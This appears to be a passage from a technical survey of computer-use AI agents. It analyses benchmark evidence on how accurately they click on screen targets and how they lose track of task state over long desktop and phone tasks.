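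Xie and colleagues object that such extreme resolutions are rare in everyday computing. Their test, OSWorld-G, has 564 examples on ordinary 720p and 1080p screenshots, taken from agents' runs on OSWorld. It is hard for reasons other than resolution. One instruction is to place the cursor between the "u" and the "c" in "duck". Others involve sliders, table cells, or one of several similar close buttons. In 54 cases the target doesn't exist and the model should refuse, as when the instruction is to open Firefox but there is no Firefox icon. In the first results, the best model, Seed1.5-VL, scored 62.9% overall and 47.0% on fine manipulation.

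Most models in that comparison never refused, and a model that never refuses can't score above 90.4%. Xie and colleagues trained their own model on more than 2.6 million mismatched instructions and screenshots to teach it to refuse, but it refused in only 4 of the 54 cases. Failing to refuse is worse for an agent than an ordinary miss, because a grounder that always returns a point will click on something even when the planner is wrong about what is on the screen.

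Xie and colleagues also rewrote every instruction so that it required no knowledge of the software. For example, they changed "Open the filter function for search settings" to a request to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score rose from 46.5% to 59%, and that of their own 7B model from 54.1% to 63.8%. So around ten points of what was scored as grounding error came from not knowing what the target looks like, which a better planner could fix by describing the target.

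The best systems now score much higher on both tests. GroundAnything scores 81.2% on OSWorld-G, though small differences between papers may mean nothing because some scores use the original instructions and others the rewritten ones. On ScreenSpot-Pro, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, less than two years after the 18.9% result. Scores are lower on UI-Vision, a larger test of desktop software. The best models scored around 25% on it in 2025, and *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports 44.7%.

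### What a single correct click leaves out

A grounding test gives the model a correct instruction for a target that is almost always visible. A live agent has to write that instruction itself, and if it names the wrong button, a grounding test would still count a perfect click on that button as a success. Many actions also need two points. To select a sentence, the agent has to press at the first letter and release after the last. Others need an earlier step, such as opening the menu that contains the target. *GlassGround* (2026) lists newer benchmarks that address some of these gaps. IGG tests targets that appear only after an interaction, and three others vary the target's position, how windows overlap, the interface layout and the instruction's wording.

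Some misses also do more harm than others. An agent that clicks just beside a menu can try again, but one that hits "Delete" instead of "Rename" may not get a second try. Accuracy on still images counts both misses equally.

Yang and colleagues found an improvement that such a test does not detect. They trained a 7B model on phone screenshots in two ways, with and without written reasoning before each click. The two versions were about equally accurate on still images, but on AndroidWorld, a set of live phone tasks, the version that reasoned finished 44% of tasks and the other 39%. In live use the model also receives the task's goal and history, which gives it something to reason about.

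### Synthetic screens and a separate grounder

A grounder has to train on many screenshots with known target positions, and labeling them by hand is slow. OSWorld-G took about half an hour of human work per example. Xie and colleagues avoided hand labeling by rendering sliders, menus and other components from code, which gave them the exact position of every part. They also extracted icons from open-source projects and installed software, exported design templates from Figma, and used GPT-4o and Claude to write descriptions. This produced 4 million examples, which they used to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. They call the data and the resulting models JEDI.

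The training raised the 7B model from 31.4% to 54.1% on OSWorld-G and from 27.6% to 39.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The OSWorld-G gain may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the test screenshots and some of the training screenshots came from agents' runs on OSWorld.

JEDI only finds targets, so it works with a planner, a general model that decides what to do. At each step the planner takes the screenshot and the history and writes an instruction such as "click the Format button in the Find and Replace dialog". JEDI turns that instruction into a point on the screen. Researchers adopted this split in 2024, when general models could reason about a screen but could rarely hit small targets on it.

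The abstract of the JEDI paper reports a rise from 23% to 51% on OSWorld. The results table in the paper's third version, dated October 2025, supports this and shows that both runs used the same planner, OpenAI's o3. It scored 23.0% when it wrote its own coordinates and 51.0% when JEDI-7B found the targets. Yang and colleagues list both figures under OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 100 steps. Better clicking therefore more than doubled whole-task success. This is close to an oracle substitution, but JEDI still misses often, so perfect grounding would presumably have added more.

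The same table suggests that grounding was not the only bottleneck in 2025. With GPT-4o as the planner, adding JEDI-7B raised success from 5.0% to 27.0%. Keeping JEDI and replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised it another 24 points, to 51.0%, compared with the 28 points gained by adding JEDI to o3. (The GPT-4o result is from the original OSWorld and the o3 result is from the repaired edition, but o3 alone scores only three points higher on the repaired one.) Neither component did much without the other. An agent that clicks accurately still fails if it chooses the wrong target, as GPT-4o often did.

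### Routing among specialist grounders

JEDI handles every kind of target with one model, whereas *Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) divides the job among three tools. A visual grounder, UI-TARS-72B, takes a description of a button or icon and returns a point. To select text, the agent supplies the first and last words of the passage, and ordinary character-recognition software locates them on the screen. For spreadsheets, the agent lists cells and values, and a program writes them directly into the sheet. The planner chooses a tool for each action and can switch tools during a task. In one run, it failed to select a paragraph with the visual grounder, then succeeded with the text tool.

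Each tool suits a job that is awkward to do by clicking. Spreadsheet columns can have any width, so it is hard to tell from a cell's name where the cell is on the screen. A visual model's estimate of where a word starts or ends can easily be off by a letter. The spreadsheet tool arguably doesn't do grounding at all, since it doesn't click anything.

On a sample of 65 OSWorld tasks, routing raised success from 27.7% to 30.8% with a limit of 15 steps, and from 33.8% to 38.5% with a limit of 50. Those gains amount to two and three more tasks, which could easily be luck. Agashe and colleagues also reran tasks in which the agent had used one of the special tools, this time without that tool. The share of completed subtasks fell from 70.6% to 65.2% without the text tool and from 73.7% to 69.4% without the spreadsheet tool. All of these changes are in the expected direction, but small. The agent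 could often manage with the visual grounder alone, given a few more attempts.

Agent S2 as a whole did much better than its rivals. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the planner, it finished 34.5% of OSWorld's tasks in 50 steps, while Anthropic's own agent finished 26.0% with the same model. But Agent S2 also rewrites its plan after every subgoal and uses stored experience, so grounding can explain only part of that gap. At 50 steps, replanning alone added four completed tasks out of the 65, while routing added three. In the error analysis, planning failures had replaced grounding failures as the most common kind.

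### Looking twice

Zooming in deals with small targets more directly, and it requires no training. Li and colleagues tried several versions with OS-Atlas-7B, which hit 18.9% of ScreenSpot-Pro's targets in a single pass. The simplest, ReGround, crops a 1024×1024 region of the original image around the model's first guess and runs the model again on the crop. That raised accuracy to 40.2%. Two more elaborate methods, which halve the view in each of three rounds, reached only 31.0% and 31.9%.

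Crop size matters a good deal. With 512-pixel crops, ReGround scored 25.1%, probably because the crops left out the surroundings that show which panel they come from. A larger crop keeps more context but makes the target smaller relative to the image. The best size also depends on the model. UGround, another grounder, did best with 768-pixel crops and gained far less.

ReGround can't recover from a first guess that is far off, since the target is then outside the crop. In one example, the instruction was to delete a file, but the model's first guess landed on a code editor in the background. After zooming in, it chose a different element in the same wrong window. In ScreenSeekeR, Li and colleagues' own method, GPT-4o predicts which part of the screen should contain the target and which controls are likely to be next to it. For example, a "new" button is often beside "delete". The grounder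 then searches those regions, starting with the most promising, and GPT-4o checks what it finds. Accuracy rose to 48.1%. GPT-4o almost never hit a target itself, but its predictions about software layouts were good enough to guide a model that could. Even so, accuracy on icons only reached 22.4%, against 64.1% for text, so enlarging an unfamiliar icon evidently isn't enough for the model to identify what it does.

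Newer base models gain less from zooming, as one would expect if they lose less detail in the first place. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* tests SPARK, a training-free method for choosing which regions to inspect. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 25.2 points, to 52.5%, but the newer Qwen3-VL's by only 13.9 points, to 68.7%. Qwen3-VL still improved a lot on icons, from 35.8% to 67.9% in office programs, though it reached only 40.6% on icons in computer-aided design.

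*MHVF* (2026) collects results from many such methods. The highest score is 87.9%, from GPT-5.5 with staged cropping. The results can't be used to rank the methods because the base models differ greatly in strength, but they show that zooming could bring a strong model close to 90% before general models reached that level in a single pass.

These gains were measured on still screenshots. Li and colleagues left tests of whole tasks out of ScreenSpot-Pro to avoid legal trouble over software licenses, so its results can't show how many more CAD or video-editing jobs an agent would complete with a better zoom. In live use, each extra look takes time, and on a moving screen the target may have moved before the second look ends.

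### Rewarding hits instead of centers

Reinforcement learning can remove the mismatch between training on exact centers and scoring by boxes. Yang and colleagues train their grounder, GTA1, by having it guess several times for the same screenshot and instruction. Each guess that lands in the box earns a reward of 1, and each miss earns 0. The training algorithm then compares each guess with the rest of its group:

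Aₙ = (rₙ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rₙ is the reward for guess n, and its advantage Aₙ determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that guess. If two of eight guesses hit, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each hit has an advantage of about +1.7 and each miss about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to repeat the hits, wherever in the box they landed. If all eight guesses hit, or all eight miss, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example.

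Yang and colleagues first discard examples in which the labeled box doesn't match any element that OmniParser detects, because training on a wrong box would reward wrong clicks. Boxes can be misplaced, for instance, when a page is still moving as the recorder saves it.

The simple reward beat more elaborate ones. With a reward for hits alone, the 7B model scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, up from 42.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, its likely starting point. Requiring written reasoning before each answer lowered the score to 46.9%, and adding a reward for predicting the target's whole outline, which is harder to learn and unnecessary for a click, lowered it to 42.2%.

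More recent base models seem to already provide most of this benefit. BiGrounder applies supervised training and then reinforcement learning to Qwen3.5-9B, which raises the model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 65.2% to 65.7%. The score on another grounding test rises by almost five points, so the method still helps, but improvements are no longer as easy to get as they were in 2025. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* instead trains on each benchmark's own screenshots and instructions, without the answers, so its scores are a poor guide to performance on software the model wasn't trained on.

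Yang and colleagues ran both sizes of GTA1 with the same planners. Comparing the two shows how much an improvement in clicking helps when clicking is already fairly good. All runs below had a 100-step limit.

| Planner | Grounder | Grounder's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro | Success on OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | none | – | 23.0% |
| o3 | JEDI-7B | 39.5% | 51.0% |
| o3 | GTA1-7B | 50.1% | 53.1% |
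| o3 | GTA1-32B | 63.6% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | GTA1-7B | 50.1% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5 | GTA1-32B | 63.6% | 63.4% |

Adding the first competent grounder to o3 gained 28 points. Replacing that grounder with GTA1-32B, which hits 24 percentage points more of ScreenSpot-Pro's targets, gained only 4.4 more, and some of that may come from the candidate-and-judge method that GTA1 also uses. With either o3 or GPT-5 as the planner, the larger GTA1 scored a little over two points higher than the smaller one, which is within the sampling error of a single run. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added about eight points.

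This is probably because OSWorld's screens are much easier than ScreenSpot-Pro's. On a 1080p desktop with large buttons, a grounder that fails on AutoCAD's toolbar may already hit nearly every target it needs to. If so, a zooming method that adds 14 points on ScreenSpot-Pro would probably add very little on OSWorld but help an AutoCAD user much more. Results on WindowsAgentArena, a similar set of Windows tasks, are consistent with this explanation, as the larger grounder gained 3.3 points with o3 and 1.4 with GPT-5.

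### Several candidates and a judge

The other half of GTA1 tries to improve the choice of action. At each step the planner proposes several actions, such as clicking "Format…" or pressing Ctrl+H. A judge, which can be the same model, picks the one that best suits the user's request and the current screen. The grounder computes a point only after this choice. Yang and colleagues compare single actions rather than whole plans because an agent can't safely try out a sequence on a live computer and undo it afterward.

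With o3 and GTA1-7B, raising the number of candidates from one to eight increased success on the original OSWorld from 41.3% to 43.4% at 50 steps and from 43.4% to 45.2% at 100. Doubling the limit from 50 to 100 steps with a single candidate also raised success to 43.4%. Extra candidates may still be preferable where time matters, because the planner can generate them in parallel. Smaller agents seem to benefit more, since UI-TARS-1.5-7B did better in 15 steps with 32 candidates than in 100 steps with one.

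The single-candidate run also supports the JEDI result. On the original OSWorld, o3 scored 20.1% alone and 43.4% with GTA1-7B and no judging. This 23-point gain is nearly the same as the gain with JEDI, even though the grounder and the edition of the benchmark were different. The two teams overlap, and both are partly at Salesforce, but the similar gains still make it unlikely that the doubling was a quirk of one setup.

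### General models without a grounder

The planners in those experiments could barely click. Claude Sonnet 4 already completed 43.9% of OSWorld's tasks in 2025 without a separate grounder, compared with 23.0% for o3 alone in the same table. By late 2026 the best general models had overtaken the specialists. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, and the same list gives 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most specialist grounders of around eight billion parameters score about 60% in *GroundGUI*'s (2026) comparison, and the best one in MHVF's list scores 80.9%. A separate grounder still makes sense when the planner clicks badly or a small open model is cheaper to run, but adding one to the strongest models would now probably reduce accuracy.

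Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra gives a rough idea of how much missed clicks still lower agents' scores. The miss rate on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by two thirds, from 23.1% to 7.3%. On the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the partial score rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, which reduced the lost credit by only a fifth. Some of that improvement must have other causes, because Astra is also better at planning and at long contexts. The comparison isn't controlled, and most targets in OSWorld 2.0 are presumably larger than those in ScreenSpot-Pro. Still, if misplaced clicks had caused most of Sol's lost credit, removing so many of them should have recovered more of it.

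## Keeping track of the task across many steps

If misplaced clicks explain only some of the points agents lose on long tasks, losing track of the task state may explain some of the rest. An agent can find every button and still fail because it no longer has the number it needs to type.

### Where the task state lives

An ordinary agent has no separate store for the task state, only the context that the harness sends to the model at each step. Besides the instruction and the last few screenshots, the context usually holds a text history of earlier actions, such as "clicked Reply", sometimes with the reasoning the model wrote before each one. The software also holds part of the state. A half-filled form shows which fields are done, and the agent can reopen a receipt if the context still mentions it.

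Agents differ most in the text history they keep. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of memory on Android phones, sorts 11 agents into five designs. CogAgent keeps no history. SeeAct strings its past actions together by a fixed rule. AppAgent keeps each action along with the reasoning behind it, and UI-TARS resends the last few turns of its conversation. M3A and Agent S2 run a second process that summarizes events during the task. Only this last design assigns a model to decide what to keep. In the others, a fact from an old screen stays in the history only if the model happened to include it in its output.

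### What old screenshots cost

A 1080p screenshot takes about 2,650 tokens, so 100 of them take about 265,000. Some current models can hold that much, but the harness has to resend the history at every step. Over a 100-step task, an agent that keeps every screenshot processes about 13.4 million image tokens, while one that keeps the last three processes about 0.8 million. Providers charge less for recently processed input, which narrows the price gap, but a model that keeps every screenshot still has to find the right one among a hundred similar images.

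The reimbursement task in OSWorld 2.0 shows what an agent can lose when its harness drops old screenshots. In one 493-step run, the agent reads a travel policy at step 9 and learns that conference airfare goes under account code 10120 and living expenses under 10148. It doesn't start filling in the expense report until step 290. A harness that keeps three screenshots would have dropped the policy page by step 12, and a history entry like "scrolled down" doesn't contain the codes. The agent would then have to rely on any notes it had made or go back to the policy.

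An agent can also lose less obvious information. It may search an empty folder a second time because nothing in its context records that the folder was empty. And it can't check a number in its notes against a screen it no longer has.

### Four ways to lose track

An agent may never record a fact. In OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task, a delayed approval for a Salesforce purchase arrives after the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.7 filled in the order form without it.

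An agent may also lose track of part of its task. Liu and colleagues asked UI-TARS-1.5-7B to find a chart of smartphone sales and copy the top three brands and their market shares into a note. The agent found the chart at step 5, reasoned that this was the information it was looking for, and ended the task without writing the note, even though the instruction was presumably still in its context.

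Sometimes the agent recalls a fact incorrectly. The same model had to look up stock prices and calculate the total value of 50 Nvidia shares and 75 Apple shares. It used the right price for Nvidia, $169.92. For Apple it used $143.92, although the screen at step 9 had shown $226.91, so its answer was $19,290 instead of about $25,514. Both prices were six steps old when the agent used them, so both screenshots had probably left its five-turn window. The agent may have gotten the Nvidia price right because it had written it down.

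Finally, the agent may fail to update a fact when the task changes. Late in the purchase-order task, a manager raises the limit on hardware purchases from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. An agent that still applies the old limit will fill in the form incorrectly, even though it remembers that limit accurately.

Forgetting a fact and missing an update need different remedies. A longer context can help an agent recover a fact it has lost, but it doesn't help with an update in a chat window that the agent never reopened.

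### OSWorld 2.0's long office tasks

OSWorld 2.0 has the most detailed published record of such failures on desktops. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of its 108 tasks, and two people estimated how long each task would take a skilled user. The tasks run on a real desktop with 31 websites, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and a bank. Because the benchmark hosts these sites itself, it can deliver a message during a task and later check exactly what the agent submitted. A simulated user answers questions if the agent asks. The score depends only on the final state, and a language model judges about 12% of it.

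The benchmark's best-known figures come from different runs. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls, making one call per step, and in that setup it finished 13.9% of tasks with a partial score of 49.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks making several calls per step, with an average of 482 calls in 103 steps. The details below describe these mid-2026 agents, not the stronger ones that followed.

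Completion falls with the length of the task:

| Expected human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

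The zeros in the last row are inconclusive, because an agent with a 5% chance of finishing each task would still finish none of 17 about 42% of the time. The row also leaves out Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study.

In the rest of the table, failures don't seem to come from small errors accumulating at a steady rate. If an agent finished 20% of 30-minute tasks and failed at a constant rate per minute, it would finish about 0.3% of 110-minute tasks. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both finished 16.7% of the tasks in that range. Completion rates barely fall for tasks up to about two and a quarter hours long, then drop sharply. Most failures on shorter tasks must therefore have causes other than length.

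*OSWORLD 2.0* makes a similar point by comparing how hard tasks are for people and for agents. It counts a task as hard for agents if five models averaged a partial score below 30%, and as easy if they averaged above 70%. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of those that take between half an hour and two hours and 44.4% of shorter ones. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were easy for agents. The paper contrasts this with software engineering, where earlier research found that human completion time predicts agents' success well. It attributes the difference to tasks that need quick reactions or careful visual checking, which people find almost effortless.

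Human time does seem to be an imperfect predictor, but the 11.1% is weak evidence for that. The percentages fit a split of 9 short, 61 medium and 38 long tasks, so the 11.1% would be one task out of nine. The bar for "easy" was also very high. The five models apparently included MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, which average about 22%. If those two scored 22% on a task and the other three got full marks, the average would be 69%, and the task would not count as easy.

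### Hidden state

The benchmark's annotators tagged each task with the kinds of difficulty it contains. Four of the ten tags concern state that the instruction doesn't supply. Implicit-state inference means finding information the instruction leaves out, such as an employee number in an old report. Multi-item state tracking means keeping many rows or records consistent. Conflict disambiguation means deciding which of two contradictory sources to trust. A dynamic environment is one where new information arrives during the task.

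An agent may fail a task before reaching the difficulty the task is tagged with, so a low score on tagged tasks doesn't show that the difficulty caused the failures. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore labels each run separately for each tag. "Handled" means that the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it, as when GPT-5.5 reconciled a schedule in email attachments with the user's calendar. "Blocked" means that the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it, as when MiniMax M3 identified a set of job applicants but delivered only one of the CVs. "Untested" means that the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for another reason, or found a way around it.

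From an audit of three models, the paper concludes that agents are weakest at recovering and maintaining hidden state, and it calls the four hidden-state categories the lowest-scoring. Its own table of partial scores doesn't bear that out:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit-state inference | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% |
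| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Dynamic environment | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Multimodal editing | 30 | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Tutorial following | 22 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| Proactive interaction | 6 | 52.0% | 43.1% |
| Streaming interaction | 6 | 36.1% | 57.8% |

Both models average about 49%, with some of the four hidden-state categories above that and some below. Following a tutorial was harder for both. Tasks carry 2.7 tags on average, which also blurs the differences between rows. So the argument that hidden state is the main weakness depends on the Blocked labels, which are judgments about why a run failed.

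The individual cases are more convincing, though they rarely involve memory alone. In the purchase-order task, an accountant's agent has to apply a manager's rules to a list of requests. While reading one request, it gets a notification that a manager has reversed an earlier decision about a camera, and it gets another about the new hardware limit and supplier. To get the form right, the agent has to notice each message, open it, work out which finished rows it affects, and change them. MiniMax M3 picked up most of the early rules and some of the late corrections but, like Opus 4.7, missed the Salesforce approval. It also changed a row it was supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.5 overwrote the same row because it edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly, an error that has little to do with memory.

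The reimbursement run scored 0.76. The agent had to combine the account codes from the policy, the receipts in the inbox, the charges in the bank account, and an employee number from an earlier report, which it found at step 139. One receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, $260.61 in fees and $247.38 in taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so the agent had several chances to copy the wrong figure. It submitted the report with the wrong location for a daily allowance and some images missing from the attachments. *OSWORLD 2.0* cites this task as an example of agents forgetting details they gathered early. But it attributes the difficulty of this run both to reading precise policy rules and to carrying them through 490 steps, and either could have caused the wrong location.

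### Memory tasks on phones

MemGUI-Bench tests memory more directly. Of its 128 tasks in 26 Android apps, 115 require the agent to carry information from one screen to another, and the other 13 are ordinary tasks for comparison. Human annotators needed 3 to 160 steps per task, 36 on average. In one of the longest tasks, the agent must write a note listing the address, rent and number of bedrooms of ten Denver apartments, sorted by rent. The tasks come in pairs with similar demands, and each agent gets up to three attempts, so the benchmark can also test cross-task memory.

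As well as success, Liu and colleagues measure how much of the required information the agent used correctly:

IRRᵢ = Cᵢ / Tᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the number of facts that task i requires, and Cᵢ is the number that the agent recalled and used correctly. An agent that gets 24 of the 30 apartment facts right has an information retention rate of 80%, even though it fails the task.

The best agent on a first attempt, M3A with Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 32.8% of the tasks. GUI-Owl-7B finished 6.2%, compared with 66.4% on AndroidWorld, an older test with few memory demands. Liu and colleagues take such drops as a sign that agents can do well on standard tests despite poor memory. Memory probably explains only part of the drop, since many of the new tasks are also long and 78% involve more than one app. The 13 ordinary tasks allow a fairer comparison, though the sample is small. M3A's scores imply that it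 finished 9 of those 13 and 33 of the 115 memory tasks.

Liu and colleagues also removed M3A's running summary, and its success rate on a 40-task sample fell from 32.5% to 2.5%. This shows that the agent needs a memory, but not that memory is the bottleneck, since removing its ability to click would have been just as damaging. Improving the agent's memory is a more informative test. When M3A could keep its whole conversation in Gemini's context, its success rate on the full set rose from 32.8% to 51.6%. The same model read the screens and chose the actions in both cases, so the gain of about 19 points came from better access to the agent's history.

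### What the timeouts hide

Liu and colleagues then classify the failures in 1,265 task executions. That number matches the failed first attempts of all 11 agents, which made 1,408 first attempts and succeeded in about 143. Most of the failures were timeouts, where the agent ran out of steps. For the 343 others, they name five types:

- **Partial memory hallucination:** the agent uses some of the required facts correctly but not all, as with the Apple share price.
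- **Process memory hallucination:** it loses track of what it is supposed to be doing, as with the smartphone chart.
- **Output memory hallucination:** it carries out the steps but fails to reproduce the information at the end.
- **Knowledge deficiency:** it lacks some necessary knowledge. In one case, the agent opened Google Calendar when the task called for a different calendar app.
- **Intent misunderstanding:** it misinterprets the request.

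The three memory types make up 58.9% of these 343 failures on average, and the paper concludes that memory is the primary bottleneck. But that is about 202 failures, only 16% of the full 1,265. The 922 or so failures outside the group of 343 have no assigned cause beyond running out of steps. Memory's share of all failures could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if none of those 922 came from memory problems, to 89%, if all of them did.

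Timeouts surely occur both with and without forgetting. In the paper's example, which doesn't involve forgetting, an agent renaming a recording used a separate action to delete each character of the old name until it reached the 17-step limit. But an agent that forgets which listings it has already opened would keep reopening them and also run out of steps.

Agent S2's results narrow the range somewhat, because only 22.6% of its failures were timeouts, compared with 93.9% of AppAgent's. The paper gives two figures, 58.2% and 66.7%, for the share of Agent S2's other failures that were partial memory hallucinations. With either figure, this type accounts for roughly half of all its failures. Incomplete or wrong facts seem to be the main problem on these tasks for an agent that can reach the end of most of them. However, Liu and colleagues chose the tasks for their memory demands, so the share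 would probably be lower in ordinary use.

The classification is less reliable than the percentages suggest. A language-model judge decides whether each run succeeded. In the configuration used for the main results, about one in six of the memory-benchmark runs it marked as successful had failed, and it marked one in five of the successful runs as failures. The failure types also overlap. In the example of an output failure, M3A viewed two lists of nine apps each and copied four names from one and seven from the other. This should count as a partial failure under the paper's definition, because M3A got some of the facts right.

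More seriously, none of the five types covers misreading. If an agent reads $226.91 as $228.91 and remembers the wrong number, the retention rate counts this as a failure to recall. Some of the 58.9% may therefore be perception errors.

### Stale memory

A note that was correct when the agent wrote it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) studies such stale notes in a simple game where the agent has to cross an 8×8 grid of ice without stepping into a hole. The agent has one note for each of the 64 squares, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". Before it starts, the game turns some ice into holes and some holes into ice, which makes about 14% of the notes wrong in the setting below. The agent sees the whole current grid, so it has all the information it needs without the notes.

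This table shows how often each model died when the grid came as text:

| Model | No notes | Stale notes | Notes the model had checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o died more than twice as often with stale notes as with none. Its fatal runs usually lasted only 8.5 steps, compared with 14.5 for successful runs, which suggests that it walked straight into squares marked safe in its notes. The effect depends heavily on the model, and Qwen was hardly affected.

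In the last column, the model first compared its notes with the current grid and deleted those it judged out of date. Sun and Zhang also ran GPT-4o with perfect labels for the stale notes (an oracle substitution). Success changed by no more than two percentage points, so finding the stale notes no longer limited GPT-4o's performance. It still died in nearly a third of its runs, about as often as with no notes. These deaths were failures of decision, because the model stepped into holes shown on the current grid.

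An agent on a desktop has a harder problem in one respect, because a changed price or a corrected budget may be on a page it has left, whereas the grid always shows the new hole. The agent can't notice that the page conflicts with its notes while it is looking at another screen.

### Forgotten or never read

Sun and Zhang's game also provides a clear way to tell a memory failure from a reading failure. They gave the models the same notes and the same changed grids, but as images instead of text. If a model spots stale notes when the grid is text but misses them when it is an image, the problem lies in reading the image. Qwen did about equally well with text and images. GLM-5.1's F1 score fell from about 0.90 with text to 0.067 with images (1 is perfect). With images, it flagged notes that wrongly called a deadly hole safe no more often than it flagged correct notes.

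Sun and Zhang attribute this to GLM following its notes and ignoring the picture, but their navigation results suggest that it couldn't recognize what the picture showed. Without notes, GLM reached the goal in none of 90 attempts from images, but in at least 83% of attempts from text. With stale notes, it succeeded in up to 23% of attempts from images, evidently because even an outdated map helps a model that can't read the current one. As with GLM, stale notes hurt GPT-4o when the grid was text and seemed to help when it was an image, though there were few image runs.

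*ECHOES* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a measure for screen agents, the perception–memory fidelity gap:

G = max(0, Sⱽ − Sᴹ)

Sⱽ is the model's score on questions about a screen when it can see the screen, and Sᴹ is its score when it has only the text notes it wrote. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly from screenshots and 60% from its notes. The 30-point gap measures the information lost in the notes, and the 10% it gets wrong from screenshots are reading errors. If it scores 60% both ways, the gap is zero and all its errors are reading errors.

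The gap doesn't show whether the model left a fact out of its notes or wrote it down wrongly. It may also make live reading look better than it is, because a question such as "What is the account code for airfare?" directs the model's attention to the right line. During a task, nobody tells the agent which line will matter 280 steps later.

Published failure counts are seldom based on a test like this, and their categories often determine in advance whether a failure is attributed to perception or memory. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) sorts screen agents' failures into faulty decisions, misread states, overlooked operations and missed clicks, with no category for memory. If an agent wrongly believes it has already applied a filter, the paper counts this as misreading the screen. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) has a memory category for web agents that drop earlier observations,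 constraints or details of the options they are comparing. The mistaken belief about the filter could be a failure of perception or memory, depending on whether the agent misread the page or confused it with one it had seen earlier.

An investigator can usually find out where a single wrong fact came from. For the Apple share price, the first step is to show the model the screenshot from step 9 again several times and ask for the price. If it often answers $143.92, it misread the screen. If it reliably answers $226.91, the agent's text history should show whether it ever wrote the price down, and whether it wrote the right one. If a correct entry had dropped out of the context by step 15, the harness lost it. If the correct entry was still there, the model had the right number in its context but used another.

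## Memory designs and what they improve

If the model read the Apple share price correctly and the harness then discarded it, the simplest fix is to keep more of what the agent has seen. More elaborate designs select what to record and when to retrieve it. Most of these are forms of working memory, but cross-task memory supplies records of earlier tasks. Those records can show an agent how to add a slide transition, but they don't include a price it read ten steps ago in the current task.

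### Recent screenshots

The most common design keeps the last k screenshots and a text record of every action, so the model does not choose what to keep. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant that leaves the latest screenshot unmarked but marks recent actions on the older ones to show the model where it clicked.

The best number of past screenshots to keep is probably small for short desktop tasks. *Mano Technical Report* (2025) tested zero to four on OSWorld-Verified and found that two worked best. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, compared settings more carefully, with five runs each on 309 OSWorld tasks. Their agent used Qwen3-VL-8B and could call text-based tools as well as click. It finished 34.5% of tasks when it kept the last four screenshots and 30.6% when it kept two. Keeping two cut the input from 337,000 tokens per task to 226,000. A version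 of the model that doesn't reason before acting gained nothing from the extra screenshots.

Fan and colleagues suspected that the model did worse with the shorter context because it had never trained on one. They trained it by reinforcement learning with two screenshots, and with a placeholder for any screenshot that followed a successful tool call. It then scored 37.8%, compared with 33.0% for the untrained model with the longer context, at about half the input cost. But most of that gain came from the 74 training tasks, and on the other 235 the difference was only 0.8 points. A model trained the same way with the longer context reached 41.0%, so the longer context still seems to be better.

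A longer history requires more computation per step, but it can offset some of that by shortening the run. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) varied the history window on 23 tasks in QuPath, a program for analyzing microscope images. Runs averaged 52 steps with a window of 1, 27 with a window of 5 and 22 with a window of 10, and a window of 15 did not shorten them further. This is presumably because an agent repeats itself less when it can see what it has already tried. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), GPT-5 also did better when it could see more of its past steps, especially in the statistics software R, but in computer-aided design a plain list of past steps was not enough.

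### Facts the harness keeps for the model

Some of what an agent needs never appears in a screenshot, such as how many actions it has left. The openJiuwen harness keeps track of several such facts with ordinary code and makes no extra model calls in its main loop. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* describes how it assembles the context before each call:

1. **Permanent facts come first.** These are a snapshot of the machine (installed versions, open windows, files and the date), notes on the relevant applications, and the instruction with a briefing.
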